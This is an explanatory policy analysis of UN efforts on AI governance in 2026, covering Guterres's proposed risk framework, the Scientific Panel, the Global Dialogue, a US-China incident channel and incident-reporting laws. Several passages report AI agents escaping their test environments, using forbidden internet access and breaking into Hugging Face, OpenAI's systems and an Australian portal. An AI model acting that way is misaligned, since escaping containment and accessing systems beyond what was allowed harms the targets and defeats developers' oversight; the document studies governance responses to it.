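Guterres developed his proposal in stages. On 16 September he said that governments needed a shared understanding of when more powerful systems require stronger safeguards, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 22 September he mentioned a multilateral framework to the General Assembly. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, he named the framework, listed its contents and set a one-year deadline for it.

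He had some reason to expect an audience. The UN counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Khalilur Rahman's count was slightly lower, at 128 delegations, up from five in 2022. Together, the two counts suggest that nearly all of the increase came after ChatGPT appeared.

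The AI Risk Management Framework would include:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods of testing in every country
- standards and safeguards that are clearly defined
- a minimum level of transparency
- evaluators and supervisors for advanced models who are independent of the developers
- help for countries that could not otherwise apply the rest

Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses. If AI companies had to report them, OpenAI would probably have had to report the message board that one of its teams noticed in May, about seven weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

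He left most of the difficult choices to governments. He did not say which models count as advanced or whether the framework would be binding. He described it as "principles-based", which suggests general commitments. These are easier to agree on than detailed rules, but breaches are harder to prove. The largest gap concerns the "independent and credible oversight" he wants for the framework. The Scientific Panel is independent, but it could not supervise anyone under its present mandate. A new body would raise the same questions about access and enforcement as the institution in the joint call.

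It is also unclear where governments would negotiate. The Dialogue's May session falls about halfway through Guterres's year, but governments do not negotiate there. The Assembly could open a separate process by majority vote, but the countries with the leading developers could stay away.

So far, states have done little with the proposal. The Bridgetown summit's Call to Action calls on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. None of these steps starts negotiations on the framework. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a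 year* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, described international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream" because the United States and China both want to be ahead.

Two leaders suggested ways for countries to act without waiting for a global agreement. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a government buying access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Emmanuel Macron, speaking by video, wanted companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call before they could enter a market. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

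Both ideas rely on a country's power as a customer, and small countries have little of it. A developer might give up sales in Barbados but would hardly give up the European Union. A switch that turns off a purchased service would also have been useless against this summer's agents. Australia, for example, had not bought the agent that entered its Medicare portal. To protect itself from such agents, a country would need to influence how developers run their tests abroad, which is the strongest practical reason for a common framework.

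### Should a body open to every state set the rules?

Camelli and de Mooij (2026) make the fullest case for the UN in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They wrote the paper for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, with funding from Norway, which later helped start the joint call. They argue that a few states and companies control AI, though its consequences spread everywhere, and that if those few write the rules, alone or in a club such as the G7, the rules will reflect their power. In their view, only the UN has the legitimacy to lead, because no other body brings together every government, along with companies and civil society.

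The first step is well supported. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to figures Camelli and de Mooij take from the UN's telecommunication agency (ITU), and more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub. By their count, 118 countries take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance, so people there will be affected by decisions in which they had no say.

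The conclusion is less secure, because giving everyone affected a voice does not require everyone to agree before anything happens. A standard that ten countries wrote could still protect people in Barbados if it made OpenAI isolate its tests. Universal membership matters more for deciding who pays, who benefits and what risks are acceptable than for the technical question of how to seal a test environment. A seat at the UN also belongs to a government, whether or not its citizens chose it, and CSIS's analysts ask how non-democratic states might use their influence over the process.

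Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single document with six annexes. One annex would set out a common method for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. Others would cover access to computing power, governments' use of AI, and ways for different national rules to work together. They suggest spreading the work over the first two sessions. Governments would negotiate the annexes, but the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. The Geneva session ended with a summary and no roadmap. The May session would need a different format or a separate negotiation to produce one.

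The UN is slow when governments have to agree on a text, but the Panel can publish quickly because it doesn't need their agreement. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. The Panel's history partly supports her view. Its first report appeared 21 months after leaders promised to create the Panel. But once the Panel existed, its members published their brief less than four weeks after OpenAI's full account of the Hugging Face incident.

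The Dialogue received no new funds from the UN's regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions and the staff of existing offices. That can cover a two-day conference, but common tests and trained evaluators for countries that have none would cost much more. Interested governments could pay, but donors also gain influence over the agenda, which would weaken the claim that all members count equally. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to close part of the gap.

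Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, told the same Geneva summit that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate. The usual response is to work through technical standards, which companies often adopt voluntarily because, as Philippe Metzger of the International Electrotechnical Commission put it, a recognised standard "gives you access to markets". In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products.

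Standards are a realistic route, but whoever writes a benchmark has a large say in which models count as safe. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn the ITU's standard into a working system of tests, and Stokel-Walker found Chinese companies and institutions prominent throughout the summit's standards programme. If Western governments leave this work to others, they may later reject the results, and the world would then have two sets of tests.

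**American opposition.** CSIS's analysts concluded in 2025 that Washington's rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance". This is the most serious objection, because most of the companies the UN would want to influence are American. The rejection falls short of a boycott, since Microsoft and Meta joined the launch that their government skipped, and Strickland's presence in Geneva kept communication open. The Panel can also publish without American consent, and American officials can read its briefs.

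If the UN's bodies fail, other institutions may still pursue the global governance that Kratsios opposes. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China first proposed in 2025. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to build an alternative set of institutions. A government that wants help with AI and can't get it from the UN could turn to the new organisation, in which the United States has no vote.

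### The Assembly's autumn and the change of Secretary-General

In late November, Guterres was still asking governments to "begin discussions" on his framework, so the General Assembly had evidently not started any. The Assembly's timetable makes it hard to act quickly on AI, because the six main committees negotiate resolutions in October and November, and most resolutions reach the full Assembly for a final vote in December. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, is responsible for autonomous weapons, and governments voted on the subject there every autumn from 2023 to 2025. Such resolutions can show how many countries want a treaty, but they did not prevent November's talks in Geneva from failing.

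The vote that matters most for the Panel and the Dialogue is on the UN's 2027 budget, which the Assembly would normally approve in late December. New posts for AI would have to compete for funding with the UN's other work at a time when the organisation is short of cash. Without those posts, the two bodies will enter 2027 as dependent on donors as before.

They will also enter it under new leadership, though nobody knew whose by early December. The Security Council must recommend a candidate, and any permanent member can veto one. It held its tenth informal poll on 30 November, according to People's Daily Online's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Four days later it still could not agree on any of the eight candidates, AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported. The UN Charter does not provide for a failure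 to agree, as Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*

A change of Secretary-General does not legally affect either body, since both rest on an Assembly resolution, and the Panel's members keep their seats whoever is in office. But both bodies depend in practice on people close to the Secretary-General. His executive office helps run the Dialogue's secretariat, together with the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, according to the United Nations (2026). The digital office also coordinates the Panel's staff, under an envoy whom Guterres appointed. A new Secretary-General can replace that envoy, and would propose the Panel's next 40 members if the Assembly renews it under the same procedure.

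The framework is more vulnerable because no resolution backs it and its deadline falls almost eleven months after Guterres leaves. He said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". But the United States, which rejects international supervision of AI, will have had to at least tolerate the successor's appointment, and the successor may prefer to begin with something less contentious. The framework would then need a group of governments to sponsor it in the Assembly. The countries behind the joint call are the obvious candidates, since they have already asked for much of what is in it.

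## What analysts concluded from the week

If the countries behind the joint call sponsored Guterres's framework in the General Assembly, an idea that began with a small group would pass to a body of 193 states. Joris de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation thinks AI governance may develop in roughly this way. In an analysis of 8 October, he wrote that the high-level week had shown it "moving at three scales at once". Step by step, his argument is:

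1. Coalitions of like-minded states are acting together without waiting for everyone else.
2. The United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents.
3. The UN has processes that are open to every state, though they are still young.
4. Smaller groups can later bring what they have worked out to a forum where all states take part.
5. Therefore the separate efforts might eventually meet at the UN.

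The week's events support the first three premises well but offer much less evidence for the fourth, on which the conclusion depends. The claim is also so cautious ("might eventually") that almost nothing could disprove it. De Mooij had already argued in January, with Thibault Camelli, that the UN must lead on AI, so his view of the UN as the meeting place is unsurprising.

De Mooij acknowledges the UN's main weakness in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 30 September 2026): including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. He advised watching the months before the second Global Dialogue (3 and 4 May 2027), when the new co-chairs are expected to seek common understandings on priority subjects. Protecting children from harm by AI was one theme that stood out for him in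 the first co-chairs' summary. Few governments would oppose that, so it is a good subject for a first agreement, but it has little to do with agents that escape from tests.

### Verdicts on Washington, Beijing and the UN

Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, was more pessimistic in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026). He said on 28 September that the United States and China appeared to be heading for confrontation on AI. They had announced their incident channel three days earlier, but setting up a channel does not necessarily end a rivalry. Later events, such as the new American chip restrictions in November, mostly support his view.

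Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Whether it is depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. Some invented numbers show why:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

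Here racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, because the winner may end up with a system it cannot control. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds. A government would therefore need good evidence of what its rival was doing, which verification could supply.

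If racing while the other country holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Verification by itself would then change nothing, and only a penalty for racing could make restraint worthwhile. Trump's claim that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" implies this second ranking. He and Martin and Kelly therefore disagree largely about how dangerous it would be to win.

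Other critics doubt the UN itself. On 21 September, the day before Trump's speech, the American Enterprise Institute's *How Donald Trump Can Reinvigorate His UN Strategy* (2026) warned that the organisation risked "bankruptcy and irrelevance" without a genuine overhaul. The institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, was criticising the UN in general, and pointed to how little reform had followed Trump's demand for it in 2017. If the institute is right, de Mooij's three efforts could meet at a UN too weak to do anything with them. The Global Dialogue's dependence on donations supports the warning about bankruptcy, but the UN is short of cash partly because the United States pays late.

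Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describing the UN as a leading force in responding to AI. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI rules. They consider the choice of the next Secretary-General critical. Guterres's record partly supports this view, since he started the process that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. It also shows the limits of the office, because the United States still voted against the Panel's members.

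Argentina's president, Javier Milei, justified the American position in more general terms than Trump had. According to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), he told the General Assembly that government control over AI innovation means giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents.

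Milei's argument is a serious objection to licences, which would let an official stop a model that has harmed nobody. It is much weaker against a duty to report break-ins, because such a duty limits nobody's freedom to create. His offer of limited liability is also harder to defend after the summer's events. Depending on how Argentina wrote the law, a company there that found an agent in its servers might be unable to recover its full losses from the agent's owner.

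### Views from Asia, Africa and the Caribbean

Jahangir and Hendrix collected eleven governments' remarks from the week. They concluded that countries outside the Western AI powers and China wanted a part in writing the rules for AI, more access to the technology, and safety measures that would not widen existing gaps, while the United States and Europe debated how to regulate and slow frontier AI.

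This describes many of the speeches well, but the eleven did not form a bloc. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI, which would bind the countries that joined it. Barbados wanted rules that every state had a chance to shape. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was closer to Milei: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that it and other governments had launched outside the UN.

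Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Whoever decides when development may resume after a slowdown also decides who gets the next models. A slowdown could meet his objection if countries such as Pakistan had a say in that decision and kept access to existing models in the meantime.

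Some of these governments can bargain with resources as well as votes. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to the critical minerals they mine. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, objected to hosting data centres while people elsewhere made the decisions about AI, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He pointed to the water, energy and land that data centres use. A country can set conditions for supplying these resources, but a developer may then build elsewhere.

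Before the leaders met, the Tokyo-based Toda Peace Institute had criticised the idea of leaving AI to a club of democracies. The institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* responds to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and binding regulation was necessary. The institute takes his call for public oversight seriously, but finds him least convincing where he compares AI with nuclear weapons. The comparison still counts against a coalition of democracies, because the United States needed Soviet agreement to limit the nuclear danger. The joint call has a similar problem, although its signatories are not all democracies.

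### Did attention turn into commitment?

The week produced very little in the way of firm commitments, which specify who must do what, by when, and what happens if they fail. The US–China deal came closest on timing because it set a date for the next exchange, but by early December neither government had confirmed that the exchange had taken place. The joint call has no deadline or penalty.

Companies also took limited action. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, reported that Altman told the Security Council "we could lose control of the future to AI". He, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed Amodei's proposal to pace development but did not help work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. The same month, Trump convened several top executives, who signed an agreement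 that relied mainly on self-regulation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) also reported that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed.

The firmest dates in the calendar are for meetings. After the second Dialogue in May, Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and Japan wants to hold another "at the earliest opportunity". Governments have committed to more talks, which is some progress for countries that had never taken part in any, but this does not require developers to do anything.

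In March, before the summer's incidents, the London think tank Chatham House argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. It considered binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" until then, because private companies control the most advanced systems and the United States and China are competing for supremacy.

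The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant supports this view. Soviet authorities did not warn their neighbours, and workers at a Swedish plant raised the alarm two days later when they detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that obliges countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect others. Almost five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, governments have no comparable agreement on AI, most likely because the break-in did far less harm and most people never noticed it. Chatham House's argument is hard to test, though, because its supporters can describe any crisis that doesn't lead to an agreement as too small.

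### Do the three scales help one another or compete?

The idea that different groups of countries could govern AI together predates the September meetings. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called for a "multi-multilateral" system of several institutions with different members and jobs. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (August 2026) described a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect such groups without becoming a regulator. Small coalitions could act on shared priorities without being blocked by one unwilling government, and their work could help the wider talks.

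The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a good precedent for how a deal between rivals can lead to a much wider one. That June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed the treaty. More than 100 other countries later joined it, but France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere. The three original parties had also negotiated for years, and they could detect most forbidden tests from outside each other's territory, which no government can yet do with a dangerous AI model.

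The most useful thing for the different groups of countries to share would be a definition of an AI incident. If the signatories of the joint call agreed on one, the United States and China could use it to decide when to contact each other, and the Dialogue could recommend it to everyone else. So far, nothing obliges any of them to do this. The US–China announcements include no role for other countries, and Washington might reject a definition simply because it came from a group that wants an international institution.

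There is more evidence of competition. Tanner and colleagues counted meetings of the G7, the UN, the ITU and Chinese-led forums within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. Each offers its host a chance to shape the rules. China has its new World AI Cooperation Organization. Digital Watch reported that American diplomats said in 2025 they would work with "like-minded nations" on approaches that reflect American values. A small foreign ministry may have only one or two officials to send to all these meetings, while a large one can choose the meetings where it has most influence.

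Choosing a forum becomes a problem when a government or company uses a weak arrangement as an excuse to avoid a stronger one. The American position comes close to this, because Washington accepts a channel with China that leaves each side free to decide what to reveal but rejects supervision that would reduce this freedom. An AI company could likewise point to the self-regulation agreement at the White House when a foreign government asks for independent tests. But countries sometimes seek stronger arrangements. Türkiye signed the joint call, which creates no legal duties, and then asked the Assembly for a legally binding convention.

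The outcome probably depends on the subject. Governments can share incident reports through several channels at once, and an extra report does little harm if the definitions match. Several rival standards for a safe model would cause more trouble, because a developer will prefer the one it already passes.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each arrangement

The thought experiment below uses the break-in at Hugging Face to compare the three scales. It does not come from de Mooij or the other analysts. It supposes that each arrangement had already existed in July 2026 in the form it had by early December.

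| | Who would have had to report | To whom | How fast | What could have followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint call | Nobody | Governments would share reports with each other | No deadline | Signatories could have compared what they knew |
| US–China channel | The US government, if the break-in met the threshold for a call | The Chinese government | No published deadline | China could have checked its own systems and asked questions |
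| UN Panel and Dialogue | Nobody | Neither body has a reporting system | No deadline | The Panel could have studied the case and governments could have discussed it |

OpenAI is American and Hugging Face is Franco-American, but neither the United States nor France signed the joint call. The governments best placed to report the break-in would therefore have had no part in the arrangement. Norway and Canada would have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public statement on 16 July.

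The later Paris Call fits the case better, because both France and OpenAI support it and it includes a promise to share warnings about serious incidents. But that promise is of little use when a company does not recognise an incident as serious, as when OpenAI deleted the message board without understanding it.

The US government could have used the US–China channel to warn China only after learning of the break-in, and the channel does not oblige OpenAI to tell Washington. American officials might also have decided that the case did not concern China, since the company the agents attacked was not Chinese. That would have been a mistake if the agents had altered any of the Chinese models on Hugging Face's site, because users in many countries download them. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering, but nobody could have been sure at first. France had a more obvious interest in the attack but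 would have received no warning through the channel.

The UN's Scientific Panel published its brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the main events. The Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027, almost ten months after those events. France or any other member could have asked the Security Council to meet sooner, but an American veto could have blocked any order to OpenAI.

The Panel would also have needed OpenAI's help to establish what happened. OpenAI voluntarily let two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and the chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own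 systems.

None of the three arrangements would clearly have produced a faster warning than Hugging Face's own published account. The existing reporting deadlines are in national and state laws, which de Mooij's three scales do not include. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites laws in California and New York and Chinese rules that require rapid reports of serious incidents. It treats them as signs that rivals are reaching similar conclusions about what companies should disclose.

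California's law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers about 72 hours.

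Even the 72-hour limit might have made no difference. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company told the public. If the 72 hours had started in late May, when its team noticed the forbidden internet access, a report would have been due about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. To get that earlier warning, lawmakers would have to make companies report an agent's escape from its test environment before anyone knows whether it has done harm, and companies would have to train staff to recognise an escape.
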